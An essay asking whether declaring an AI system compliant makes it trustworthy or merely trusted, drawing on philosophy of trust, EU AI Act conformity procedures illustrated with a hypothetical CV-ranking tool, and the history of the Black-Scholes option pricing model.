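# Can declaring an AI system compliant make it trustworthy, or only make it trusted?

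## Trust, trustworthiness and the kinds of compliance claim

A compliance claim about an AI system is a public statement that the system, or the organisation behind it, meets a set of requirements. The requirements may come from a law, a technical standard or a list the company drew up itself. Developers make these claims in signed declarations, and outside bodies make them in certificates. Customers mostly see them as a seal on a website, a line in a brochure or a label on a login page. The claims exist because few people who depend on an AI system can inspect it.

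Claiming that an AI system is compliant may lead the developer to improve it, because somebody has to do the work that makes the claim true. The claim may also just increase people's confidence in an unchanged system. The difference is easy to miss because confidence rises in both cases.

An invented example shows the difference between trust and trustworthiness. A software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. A retailer with 2,000 applications for 30 posts buys a licence, and its recruiters read the top 100 CVs and reject the rest unread. The company then declares that the tool complies with requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and fair treatment of applicants. This gives the recruiters a reason to rely more on the ranking, but the tool may be no better for the applicants, who never chose it and may not know it exists.

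### What trust and trustworthiness mean

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a system or its maker, whether or not either deserves it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would make depending on them reasonable. For the CV tool, these would include ranking suitable people highly, ignoring things irrelevant to the job, and having a maker who reports faults. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction. They use a definition from organisational psychology, in which trust is willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and they separate a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness.

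The philosopher Onora O'Neill has complained that people often discuss trust in public debate but seldom connect it with trustworthiness. Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), O'Neill pointed out that such figures record attitudes, which may not match the evidence. Investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused a measles vaccine that was far safer than the disease. Trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure, and O'Neill thinks this difficulty is fundamental because untrustworthy people must hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. A survey of satisfied recruiters would therefore be little evidence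 that the CV tool is trustworthy.

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, argued that "encapsulated interest" gives one party grounds to trust another. In *Internet Capital*, Hardin (2004) explained that I trust you when you value our continuing relationship enough to make my interests part of your own. The retailer renews its licence every year, so the software company has a reason to care whether the retailer hires well. An applicant gives the company no such reason, because it loses nothing when a good CV goes unread unless somebody finds out. On Hardin's account, the retailer may therefore have grounds for trust that the applicants lack. He allowed that a party's moral commitment or character can also ground trust, though he thought this less common. For dealings with people we would not trust in any strong sense, he listed third-party certification among the devices that can secure trustworthy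 behaviour, so on his account certification substitutes for the missing relationship.

People can trust a tool or not, and the tool can deserve that trust or not, so there are four combinations. The terms for the two mismatches, "misplaced trust" and "misplaced mistrust", are O'Neill's.

| | Recruiters depend on the ranking | Recruiters do not depend on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The tool deserves it | Well-placed trust: the tool finds suitable people, and the recruiters interview from its shortlist. | Misplaced mistrust: the tool is just as good, but the recruiters have read about a rival's biased product and go through every CV by hand. |
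| The tool does not deserve it | Misplaced trust: the tool marks down anyone with a gap in employment, and the recruiters never look at the CVs it rejects. | Well-placed mistrust: the tool has the same fault, a recruiter has spotted it, and the team ignores the ranking. |

Suppose the company issues its declaration and changes nothing in the software. If the tool was good and the recruiters were needlessly wary, the declaration does some good, because they stop spending afternoons rereading and the applicants lose nothing. But if the tool had the fault and the recruiters had rightly ignored it, the declaration does harm, because they start using the tool. Schlicker and colleagues describe both errors, in which people who overestimate a system become less vigilant and people who underestimate it throw away valid outputs. So a claim that changes only belief can be useful, but its value depends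 on what the tool was like beforehand, which the recruiters cannot see.

They can see only cues. In Schlicker and colleagues' model, people judge accurately when relevant cues are available and they notice those cues and use them properly. A compliance mark is available and easy to notice, since the company puts it where buyers look. Its weak point is relevance, because a mark for good record-keeping has little bearing on how the tool treats a gap in employment. In the model, judgements also spread from one party to the next. A certifier's verdict becomes a cue for the retailer, and the retailer's purchase becomes a cue for other retailers, who may never ask what the certifier looked at. The model is conceptual, built from earlier research on how people judge each other, and was not tested in the paper.

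### Whether anyone can trust software

Some philosophers would object to the table because they deny that anybody can trust software. Their argument starts by distinguishing trust from reliance. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) repeats the philosopher Annette Baier's classic illustration. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. They relied on his habits without trusting him to keep them. Likewise, someone who oversleeps because an alarm clock failed has not been betrayed.

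*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applied the distinction to AI, in response to a European Commission expert group that had proposed trust in the technology itself as well as in its makers. Ryan sorted theories of trust by what they require of the trusted party. Rational accounts require only that its good performance be predictable. Affective accounts require goodwill, and normative accounts require a commitment that it can be held responsible for. AI meets only the rational requirement, which Ryan holds is just reliability. One of his examples, from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

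The employer is an awkward case for anyone interested in compliance, and so is a software company that tests for bias only because it fears a fine. An applicant might reasonably be content with that motive as long as the fear lasts. Hardin also treats interest as enough for trustworthiness.

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion take the opposite view of software. They hold that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and that things with functions have obligations of a kind. A heart ought to pump blood, and a diagnostic system ought to find tumours. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) add that ordinary speech supports their view, since people say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old one, which has not passed a safety test in years. The most telling objection they discuss is that YouTube's recommender system might do its job of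 keeping people watching perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. They reply that it would then be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. The reply is consistent, and it matters for compliance claims because we then have to ask what exactly a system is trustworthy *for*. A CV tool could be wholly trustworthy at predicting whom the retailer hired in the past but hopeless at finding the best applicants.

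Whether an AI system can be trustworthy is still disputed. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have the kind of commitments or obligations that trustworthiness requires. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and a means of ethics washing. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) presents his criticism alongside the work of philosophers who defend the term.

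The question about compliance can be addressed without deciding which view is right, because the maker's conduct matters on both. If people can only rely on software, any trust they have goes to the company that built, tested and described it. Ryan draws this conclusion himself, and he worries partly that talk of trustworthy machines lets companies avoid responsibility. If Kelp and Simion are right, the tool has obligations because someone gave it a function, and the company that makes it also decides whether an update leaves it able to fulfil that function. People sign declarations of conformity, so when one is false, the signatories rather than the software have misled others.

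### Trust in the institutions behind AI

Recruiters at least know that they are using the tool, but the applicants do not, and most members of the public are in the applicants' position. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) built an account of trust around the public. They observed that most models of trust in AI describe a person who forms a belief about a system, decides to accept a risk and then acts. Members of the public lack the expertise to form that belief and often cannot tell what the risks are. They also have no real choice about whether to act, since they are subject to AI they did not adopt. And no one could maintain such a relationship with every AI system that affects them.

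People already cope with this problem in other areas, such as medicine, where patients accept treatment from doctors they don't know because they trust the medical system. Knowles and Richards argue that public trust in AI has to work in the same way, as trust in an institution made up of the rules, auditors and regulators that bind AI companies, rather than in the companies themselves. Borrowing from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they hold that such an institution needs signs whose meaning people share, norms with visible penalties for breaking them, and somebody with the power to enforce them. The public then needs "the sanction of authority" from auditors who are competent to judge, rather than trust in individual AI systems.

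On this account, a company that displays a certificate strengthens public trust if the certificate is based on a genuine audit and the company draws attention to how rigorous the audit was. Trust weakens when many companies certify themselves. Knowles and Richards expect public explanations of how a model works to weaken trust too, because such explanations imply that citizens should be doing the checking. They deduce these claims from a theory, and their paper reports no survey or experiment to support them.

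The theory calls for caution. Trust in an institution rests on a perception that regulators and auditors do their jobs, and that perception can be wrong in the same two directions as the recruiters' view of the tool. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) asked whether the auditors who scrutinise accounts are themselves trustworthy. She saw no complete answer, since every guarantee eventually rests on trust in someone. She also noted that reported trust in British institutions fell in the same years that audit and monitoring expanded. This counts against the simple idea that more oversight brings more trust, although O'Neill herself distrusted the polls, since people who tell pollsters they have no faith in hospital consultants are still cross when their operation is late.

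### Who makes the claim, and what it covers

Knowles and Richards treat a certificate from a real audit and one that a company issues to itself as opposites, but the two can look much alike on a website. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards, distinguishes checks by the manufacturer or supplier (first party), by the user or purchaser (second party) and by an independent body (third party). For the CV tool, the software company might run its own tests and sign a declaration of conformity, which EU law requires before some products can be sold. The retailer might try the tool on last year's applications, or an independent body might examine it and issue a certificate. ISO's drafting rules require that a standard be usable by any of these parties, with no preference among them, so a claim that a tool "meets the standard" could rest on a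 check by any of them.

"Certification" is a narrower term. ISO's *Conformity assessment* uses it only for written assurance from an independent body. ISO does not certify anyone, so a company that calls itself "ISO certified" got its certificate from another body.

We should not assume that an outside certificate is always better than a self-declaration. A software company knows its own tool better than an outside auditor could, but it also gains the most from a pass. An outside body has less at stake in the result, unless the company it assesses chooses and pays it. O'Neill was once told, flippantly, that a manager's idea of a good auditor is one who "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away". Knowles and Richards think suppliers' declarations are useful between businesses. A firm that buys an AI component to build into a larger product can read the supplier's figures and design around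 the component's weaknesses, much as computer makers do with chips. A job applicant cannot do this. Applicants worry about the whole hiring process, which can be unfair even when every component performs to specification.

Claims also differ in what they cover. According to ISO's *Delivering supply chain confidence*, certification bodies certify products, management systems or persons. A single sales presentation could include all three kinds of certificate. A product certificate for the CV tool might state that one version stayed within specified error rates when tested on a given set of applications. A management system certificate would cover how the company operates, including who is responsible for risks, how staff record complaints and how often someone reviews the tests. A personal certificate might show only that the retailer's head of recruitment had passed a course on using AI.

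The best-known certificate in the field, for ISO/IEC 42001, is of the management kind. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard in 2023, and it is the first international standard for an AI management system. ISO says it sets requirements for "establishing, implementing, maintaining, and continually improving" such a system within an organisation. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it, so the certificate in a hiring process might belong to the retailer rather than the software company. A companion standard governs the certifiers. Its summary in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists initial certification, surveillance audits, recertification, and procedures for suspending or withdrawing a certificate.

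None of this tests how a model behaves. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), from Britain's national measurement laboratory, lists certification against a management standard such as 42001 as one dimension of certifying an AI system, and lists assessment against criteria of trustworthiness and technical testing of the AI components as separate dimensions. The software company could keep an orderly register of risks, review it on schedule and hold a valid, accurate 42001 certificate, and still sell a tool that marks people down for time spent raising children. Good management may well make such a fault easier to find, but the certificate is not evidence of that effect.

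Sellers do not always keep to the narrower meaning. BSI (2025), a British body that audits companies against the standard, says in its brochure that certification signals adherence to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". A recruiter reading that would probably think it described the tool.

### Two questions in one

O'Neill thought that systems of accountability, including audits, can give the people under scrutiny a reason to behave well and give everyone else evidence for deciding whether to trust them. She therefore asked whether a given system actually secures more trustworthy performance and whether it helps people to trust intelligently. In her view, some systems fail on one count and some on both.

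The same distinction divides the question of whether declaring an AI system compliant makes it trustworthy, or only trusted, into whether the declaration changes what the developer does and whether it changes what users do. The software company may find and fix the fault with employment gaps while it prepares to sign. The declaration has then helped to make itself true, a simple instance of what sociologists call performativity, the capacity of a statement to change the thing it describes. But the company may also tune the tool to the two or three fairness measures in the requirements and neglect the rest, as schools under pressure from league tables have steered pupils towards easier exams. The recruiters may check the ranking less, check it in better places, or ignore the mark.

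Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the other, and the two effects can work against each other. A recruiter who still reads some of the rejected CVs is one of the few people likely to notice the fault and complain to the company. If the mark persuades her to stop reading them, the company loses a reason to repair the tool.

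## Legal texts: what an EU declaration of conformity changes by being made

If the software company wants to launch its CV tool in the European Union after 2 December 2027, someone at the company will have to sign a declaration of conformity. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires one for every AI system it classes as high-risk. Signing has immediate legal consequences, even if no recruiter has heard of the declaration and the tool has not improved. These are the easiest effects of a compliance claim to establish, because they are written in the law.

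### From classification to signature

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk. These include recruitment, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. A provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a system and sells it under its own name) can avoid the high-risk classification if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But this exemption doesn't apply to any Annex III system that profiles people, such as a tool that scores applicants on their work history.

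High-risk systems must meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. The company has to manage risks, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation and make the tool keep logs. It also has to give the retailer usable instructions, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Many of these requirements are matters of degree. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no figure for how many good applicants a tool may rank too low.

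Next, the provider has to check the tool against the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, do this through a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for matters such as design, testing and data, satisfies Article 17 of the Act. It then checks its own technical documentation against the requirements and verifies that it designed and developed the tool as the documentation describes.

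It needs to do this only once. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts internal control with the Act's other procedure, which uses a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. A notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, then keeps checking that the provider does what it said it would. Internal control has no such later checks. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which evaluates assessors, but they write in their own name.

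Other systems face outside scrutiny. The maker of software that identifies faces in a crowd must use a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product. Jacobs and colleagues found that some of these procedures did not cover the maker's quality management, and they feared that a draft amendment would add this but drop the checks on the AI system itself. The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires checks on both. It left recruitment tools under internal control, although the Commission can later require notified bodies to assess them.

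The company signs the declaration only after the assessment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 47* requires the company to state that the tool meets the Section 2 requirements, keep the declaration up to date, and hold it for the authorities for ten years after launch. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex V* lists the contents, which include the system's name and type, a statement that the company alone is responsible for the declaration, any harmonised standards used, and the signatory's name and function. If the system handles personal data, the company must also state that it complies with data protection law. The list does not include error rates or the results of bias tests. Test results belong in the technical documentation, which the retailer has no right to see, although the company must give the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use.

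The company then adds the CE marking, the same two letters that appear on toys and kettles. The Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a marking by which the *provider* indicates conformity, and no regulator awards it. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number follows the letters. The mark on the CV tool will have no number, but a recruiter would need to know the marking system well to notice this and understand what it means. The last step before launch is to register the tool in a public EU database and upload a copy of the declaration, where an applicant could read it. The 2026 amendment did not change Articles 47 to 49, which govern these three steps.

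After launch, national market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, order the company to correct the tool, or take it off the market. If the company had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would do this instead. For breaches of most duties, Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the amendment extended this lower cap to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. A firm of 60 people with a turnover of €8 million would risk a fine of at most €240,000.

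The declaration covers the tool as the company assessed it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change counts as substantial only if the company did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. Day to day, the company itself has to judge whether an update is substantial.

### A later start, and one standard so far

None of these duties binds the company yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards and the national authorities were late. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the amendment, probably because there are several possible dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, took its decision on 29 June. Their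 presidents signed the text on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July.

Tools already on sale get more time, perhaps indefinitely. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date falls under the rules only if its provider significantly changes the design afterwards. (Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) If the company launches the CV tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it does not have to declare anything. This gives it a reason to launch before the start date, and may also give it a reason to leave the fault with employment gaps in place if its lawyers fear that retraining the model would count as a significant change.

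The delay was partly about harmonised standards, which translate the Act's broad requirements into technical instructions. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. They announced the first in July, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standard's reference in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

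EN 18286 covers quality management, which the Act requires in Article 17. That duty is separate from the Section 2 requirements that the company declares it has met. A company preparing its declaration today can follow an official standard for its procedures, but not for testing whether the tool is accurate or treats applicants fairly.

### What the signature brings about

In his classic *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin observed that some sentences have the grammatical form of statements but do not describe anything. Someone who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while breaking a bottle against the bow is giving the ship its name, not reporting it. Austin called such sentences performative utterances.

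Performative utterances work only if there is an accepted procedure, the right people invoke it in the right circumstances, and they carry it out correctly and completely. When one of these conditions fails, the act misfires and is not performed. A passer-by who grabs the bottle and shouts a name has not named the ship, and a man who is already married does not marry again by saying "I do". Austin treated insincerity differently. If I promise to repay you without intending to, I have still promised, and you can hold me to it. He called this an abuse of the procedure.

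The EU declaration fits this account well. Under Article 47, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration. If the company's chief executive signs without having read the test results, that is an abuse in Austin's sense, but the company is still responsible. If the retailer signs a declaration for a tool that it only uses, the procedure misfires, since the duty belongs to the provider. It also misfires if a maker of facial recognition software signs after checking its own work when the law required a notified body to check it.

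The analogy is weaker on what happens after a misfire. A bigamous marriage is void from the start, but a defective declaration can look valid, so the tool stays on sale and recruiters keep using it until an authority notices.

Article 16 of the Act already obliges every provider of a high-risk system to make it comply, whether or not the provider signs a declaration. Signing adds a dated statement about an identified product, with a named person's signature, which makes it harder for the company to deny later what it claimed. Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that a CE marking gets a product onto the market but does not protect them from product liability.

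| | Does signing bring it about? | What else does it depend on? |
|---|---|---|
| The company answers for the tool's compliance | Yes, though it largely did already | The right party signing |
| The company may sell the tool across the EU | In part | The assessment, the CE marking and registration |
| The tool keeps logs | No | Whether the engineers built this in |
| The tool ranks few good applicants too low | No | Its design, its training data and who applies |
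| The tool treats employment gaps fairly | No | The same |

The sociologist Barry Barnes extended a similar idea beyond single utterances in work that includes *Social Life as Bootstrapped Induction* (1983). If an absolute monarch declares Robin Hood an outlaw, he is an outlaw. A metal disc is money if people collectively treat it as money. In both cases the belief and the thing believed support each other, but one monarch can make someone an outlaw, while money needs a great many people to accept it.

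Permission to sell the CV tool is like the outlaw's status, since the law creates it by attaching it to certain steps. The mark's reputation is more like money, since a retailer may accept it just because other retailers do. Acceptance is enough to make a banknote work as money, but it does not improve the tool's ranking. Even if every recruiter in Europe accepted the ranking, good applicants with employment gaps would still be at the bottom. Similarly, French breast implants carried a CE marking, but their maker had still filled them with industrial silicone.

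A declaration can also change the facts in the table's lower rows, but only indirectly, for instance if the company repairs the tool because it will soon have to sign. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced this kind of causal process in financial markets. We cannot learn from the wording of the Act whether a declaration has such an effect.

### Is "compliant" a legal status or a fact?

So far I have treated compliance as a fact that the company reports. Someone might object that "compliant" is a legal term, more like "married" than "accurate", and that whoever completes the procedure is compliant.

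The presumption of conformity partly supports this. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Suppose that by 2028 such a standard on bias requires providers to compare how often a tool shortlists men and women of similar experience. The company runs the comparison, passes, and signs the declaration. It now has a legal advantage, because it can point to the standard, while an authority that doubts the tool has to show what is wrong with it.

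The authority can still succeed. It might find that the tool marks down people who took time out to raise children, and that the comparison missed this because it matched men and women on years of continuous work. The Act allows for this by listing shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the possible causes of non-compliance. By following the standard, the company gains the status of being *presumed* compliant, but it can still be wrong about whether it is compliant.

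Golf has a similar arrangement in stroke play, where players certify their own scores and a signature makes the card official. The signature doesn't change the number of strokes taken, and a player who signs for too few on a hole is normally disqualified.

For some of the Act's requirements, however, there may be no settled fact to check. Whether a tool keeps logs is a matter of fact, but whether its accuracy is "appropriate" depends on where somebody draws the line, and the Act mostly leaves this to standards, authorities and courts. A standard that sets an acceptable error rate partly settles what compliance means. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about crushed rock, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. This is one reason to care who takes part in the drafting. In November 2026, the European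 Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

I think calling a system "compliant" states a fact, though that fact depends partly on where people decide to set the thresholds. The company's signature doesn't set the thresholds or make the system compliant. The legislators evidently expected some compliant systems to be dangerous, because Article 82 says that an authority that finds a system fully compliant but still a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the provider to deal with the risk.

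### Acceptable to whom?

Even a true declaration might not show that a system deserves trust. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue this in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argue that the EU has conflated the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. Under this approach, experts judge whether a system's risks are acceptable, the system enters the market with a mark, and citizens are supposed to trust it. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and found that trust is more complicated than this. They doubt that the EU can engineer trust, and warn that people may trust systems more or less than the systems deserve.

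A defender of the Act could reply that any regulator has to decide when risks are low enough, since neither CV tools nor recruiters will rank everybody correctly. A low risk of harm is surely part of trustworthiness. The Act also sets out duties for providers, and a law can make providers behave better even if it isn't based on a good theory of public trust.

I think this reply justifies using thresholds but doesn't answer the question of who applies them. Under internal control, the company first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while the applicants bear most of it. The retailer will have to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and if a decision based on the ranking significantly affects them, they can ask for an explanation of the tool's role. They can also complain to an authority. But these protections apply only after the company has made its judgement,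 and an applicant with an employment gap might have judged the risk differently.

The criticism that the EU oversells its law is harder to answer. The Commission writes in its overview that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", but nothing in the procedure could ensure that people can trust a tool whose maker checked it once.

### Whether anyone has to test the tool properly

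In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Bernhard Nessler, Thomas Doms and Sepp Hochreiter made the more basic objection that the draft Act's conformity assessment would create an illusion of trust in systems that nobody had adequately tested. They wanted the core of the assessment to be a precise definition of the situations in which the system will operate, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a statistically valid test on independent random samples from those situations.

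The statistics matter because a small test gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose the company tests the tool on 50 suitable applicants with employment gaps, and the tool wrongly ranks five of them near the bottom. The error rate in the test is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere between 4% and 21%. With 200 errors among 2,000 applicants, the range would shrink to about 9% to 11%. Even then, the figure holds only if the company drew the sample at random from the kind of people who will apply. A test on applications to a London law firm, for example, would reveal little about how the tool ranks applicants for shop jobs in Lille.

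The final Act partly addresses this. Providers must test a high-risk system before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, and their test data must be sufficiently representative. But the draft contained similar wording on thresholds, which did not satisfy Nessler and colleagues. The provider still picks the thresholds, and the Act does not require an independent random sample. Future harmonised standards could set the thresholds and require such a sample.

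Even with better statistics, the company would also need to know which applicants were suitable before it could count the tool's errors. The retailer learns how well people work only if it hires them, so nobody finds out how well the applicants ranked lowest would have worked. The company could ask experienced recruiters to judge a random sample of CVs, but that would measure the tool's agreement with recruiters, who may themselves dislike employment gaps. It can measure more reliably whether a gap changes how otherwise similar CVs are ranked. That would catch the fault in our example if somebody thought to look for it.

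Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time inspection of an AI system is inconclusive, particularly if the system is opaque or keeps learning, so assessors must also examine how the organisation handles changes and surprises. I don't think this conflicts with what Nessler and colleagues want. A good test result in 2027 is weak evidence about the tool after two years of updates, and a well-run complaints process does little for the applicants whom an untested tool rejects in its first month. Jacobs and colleagues themselves hold that both kinds of assessment are necessary. For the CV tool, the Act leaves both assessments to the company that wants to sell it.

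## A historical case: how an option pricing model changed option prices

Providers do not have to sign declarations for high-risk systems until December 2027, so nobody can yet observe how signing affects their products. In an older case from finance, which sociologists and economists have studied closely, a description seems to have changed the thing it described. In 1973 three economists in the United States published a way to calculate the price of share options. Actual prices did not match the calculated ones well at first. Traders began to use the method, and within a few years the two matched closely. They continued to match until the stock market crash of October 1987.

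### What the formula calculates

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price (the strike price) on or before a set date. Suppose a share costs $100 today, and a call with a strike price of $100 runs for one year. If the share ends the year at $130, the holder buys it for $100 and gains $30, minus what she paid for the option. If it ends at $80, she lets the option expire and loses only what she paid.

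Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton found a way to price an option without estimating how likely the share is to rise, which investors disagree about. Suppose the share can only end the year at $120 or $90, and borrowing is free. The call will then pay $20 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by borrowing $60 and buying two thirds of a share for $66.67. If the share goes to $120, her holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after she repays the loan. If it goes to $90, her holding is worth $60, and repaying the loan leaves nothing. This combination costs her $6.67 of her own money, so the option should cost $6.67 too. If options were selling for $10, she could sell one, buy the combination and keep $3.33 whatever the share did. Profiting from price discrepancies in this way, at little or no risk, is called arbitrage.

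A real share can end the year at any price, so in the full model the trader adjusts her holding continuously. MacKenzie, in *Is Economics Performative?*, lists the assumptions. The share price follows a particular kind of random walk with a fixed volatility, trading costs nothing, and everyone can borrow and lend at the same riskless rate. For a share that pays no dividends, these lead to the Black-Scholes formula:

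C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the price of the call, S the share price, K the strike price, T the time in years, r the interest rate and σ the volatility. N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The first term is the value of the shares the trader should hold, and the second is the amount she should borrow.

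With the share price and strike price both at $100, one year to expiry, 5% interest and 20% volatility, d₁ is 0.35 and d₂ is 0.15. The trader holds $63.68 worth of shares and borrows $53.23, so the call should cost about $10.45.

She can look up every input except volatility, which measures how widely the share price will fluctuate during the life of the option. Past fluctuations are only a guide to future ones, but she can also use the formula to work out volatility from the option's market price. If the call is selling for $12.34 and the formula gives that price when volatility is 25%, then 25% is the option's *implied volatility*. A single share may have dozens of options with different strikes and dates, all at different prices. If the model is right, those that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, because volatility is a property of the share, not the option.

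### Chicago before the crash

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with the model's prices for the opening. Calls traded that day at 30 to 40% above those prices. (With the same markup, the $10.45 option would be priced at around $14, which implies a volatility of about 30% instead of 20%.) Gladstein rang Scholes in a panic and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked and told him that the model was right. Gladstein ran down the hall to ask for more money to sell the overpriced options. MacKenzie and the literary theorist Bamford tell this story in New Left Review.

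Traders couldn't do the arithmetic on a crowded trading floor, so they carried the answers on paper. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which he updated monthly. In 1975 a subscription covering 100 stocks cost $300 a month. Traders rolled the sheets into tight cylinders with only the relevant rows showing. Mark Rubinstein, an economist who became a trader on the Pacific Stock Exchange in 1976, once compared the market prices on the screen for the busiest options with those on the sheet and found that they were identical.

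Prices rarely matched Black's sheets so closely, and when they differed, traders could make money by "spreading". Suppose two calls on the same share expire on the same day, but one has an implied volatility of 18% and the other 22%. According to the model, the first is cheap relative to the second, so a trader buys the first and sells the second. The sheets also showed how many of each to trade so that gains and losses from small movements in the share price would cancel out. The trades push up the price of the first option and push down the price of the second, which narrows the gap in implied volatility.

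Rubinstein later tested the model by looking for the same gaps, using a method he explained in *Implied Binomial Trees* (Rubinstein, 1994). He took two options that differed only in strike price and found the volatility that made the larger of the formula's two errors as small as possible. Whatever the true volatility, the formula must be wrong by at least that much on one of the two options. For options on 30 large American companies between 1976 and 1978, this minimum error was about 2%, which he considered low enough for a good working guide but not for professional options market makers. For options on the S&P 500 share index in 1986, it was under 1%, even when one strike was 9% below the index and the other 9% above.

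So the formula passed its main test while traders were removing the discrepancies that would have made it fail. MacKenzie considers this the best sign that using the model helped to make it true, though he calls the evidence circumstantial. The test also misses any error in volatility that is the same for every option on a share. If every call on a share had sold at an implied volatility of 30% when the true figure was 20%, the formula would have passed perfectly even though every call was overpriced.

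The market also came to resemble the model's assumptions more closely. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) points out that in 1973 commissions were high and a Federal Reserve rule stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. An exemption later let professional options traders borrow all the money for their hedges, as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the amounts the model prescribed. Using the model therefore made its assumption about borrowing true for those traders.

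Options also became more respectable. Regulators had long suspected that they were a form of gambling, and one had compared them to marijuana and thalidomide. Burton Rissman, the exchange's former lawyer, told MacKenzie in 1999 that Black-Scholes ended the suspicion: "It wasn't speculation or gambling, it was efficient pricing." This is one man's recollection after more than two decades. If he was right, the model made officials more willing to trust the market, and it could have done so even if prices had stayed 40% too high.

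### The crash of October 1987

In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could use the model to insure themselves against falling share prices. They could do this by buying a put option, which gives the right to sell shares at a set price, but puts were expensive. Investors could instead imitate a put by trading as the model prescribed, which meant selling shares as prices fell. With the figures from our earlier example, a fund that wanted to insure 100 shares at $100 each would hold about 64 of them and keep the rest of its money in cash. If the price dropped to $80, the formula would give a holding of only about 22, so the fund would have to sell 42 shares in a falling market. One fund could do this without affecting anyone else, but by 1987 many large institutions had bought this "portfolio insurance", and they would all need to sell at once if prices fell.

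On 19 October the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, its worst day ever. Futures on the S&P 500, the portfolio insurers' main instrument, fell by 29%. If share prices had followed the model's random walk, the probability of that fall would have been 10 to the power of −160. The futures trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that if he made all the sales the method required, prices would "go to zero". MacKenzie and Bamford accept in New Left Review that nobody can be sure how much of the crash the insurers caused. To the extent that they did cause it, people following the model produced an event that was practically impossible under it.

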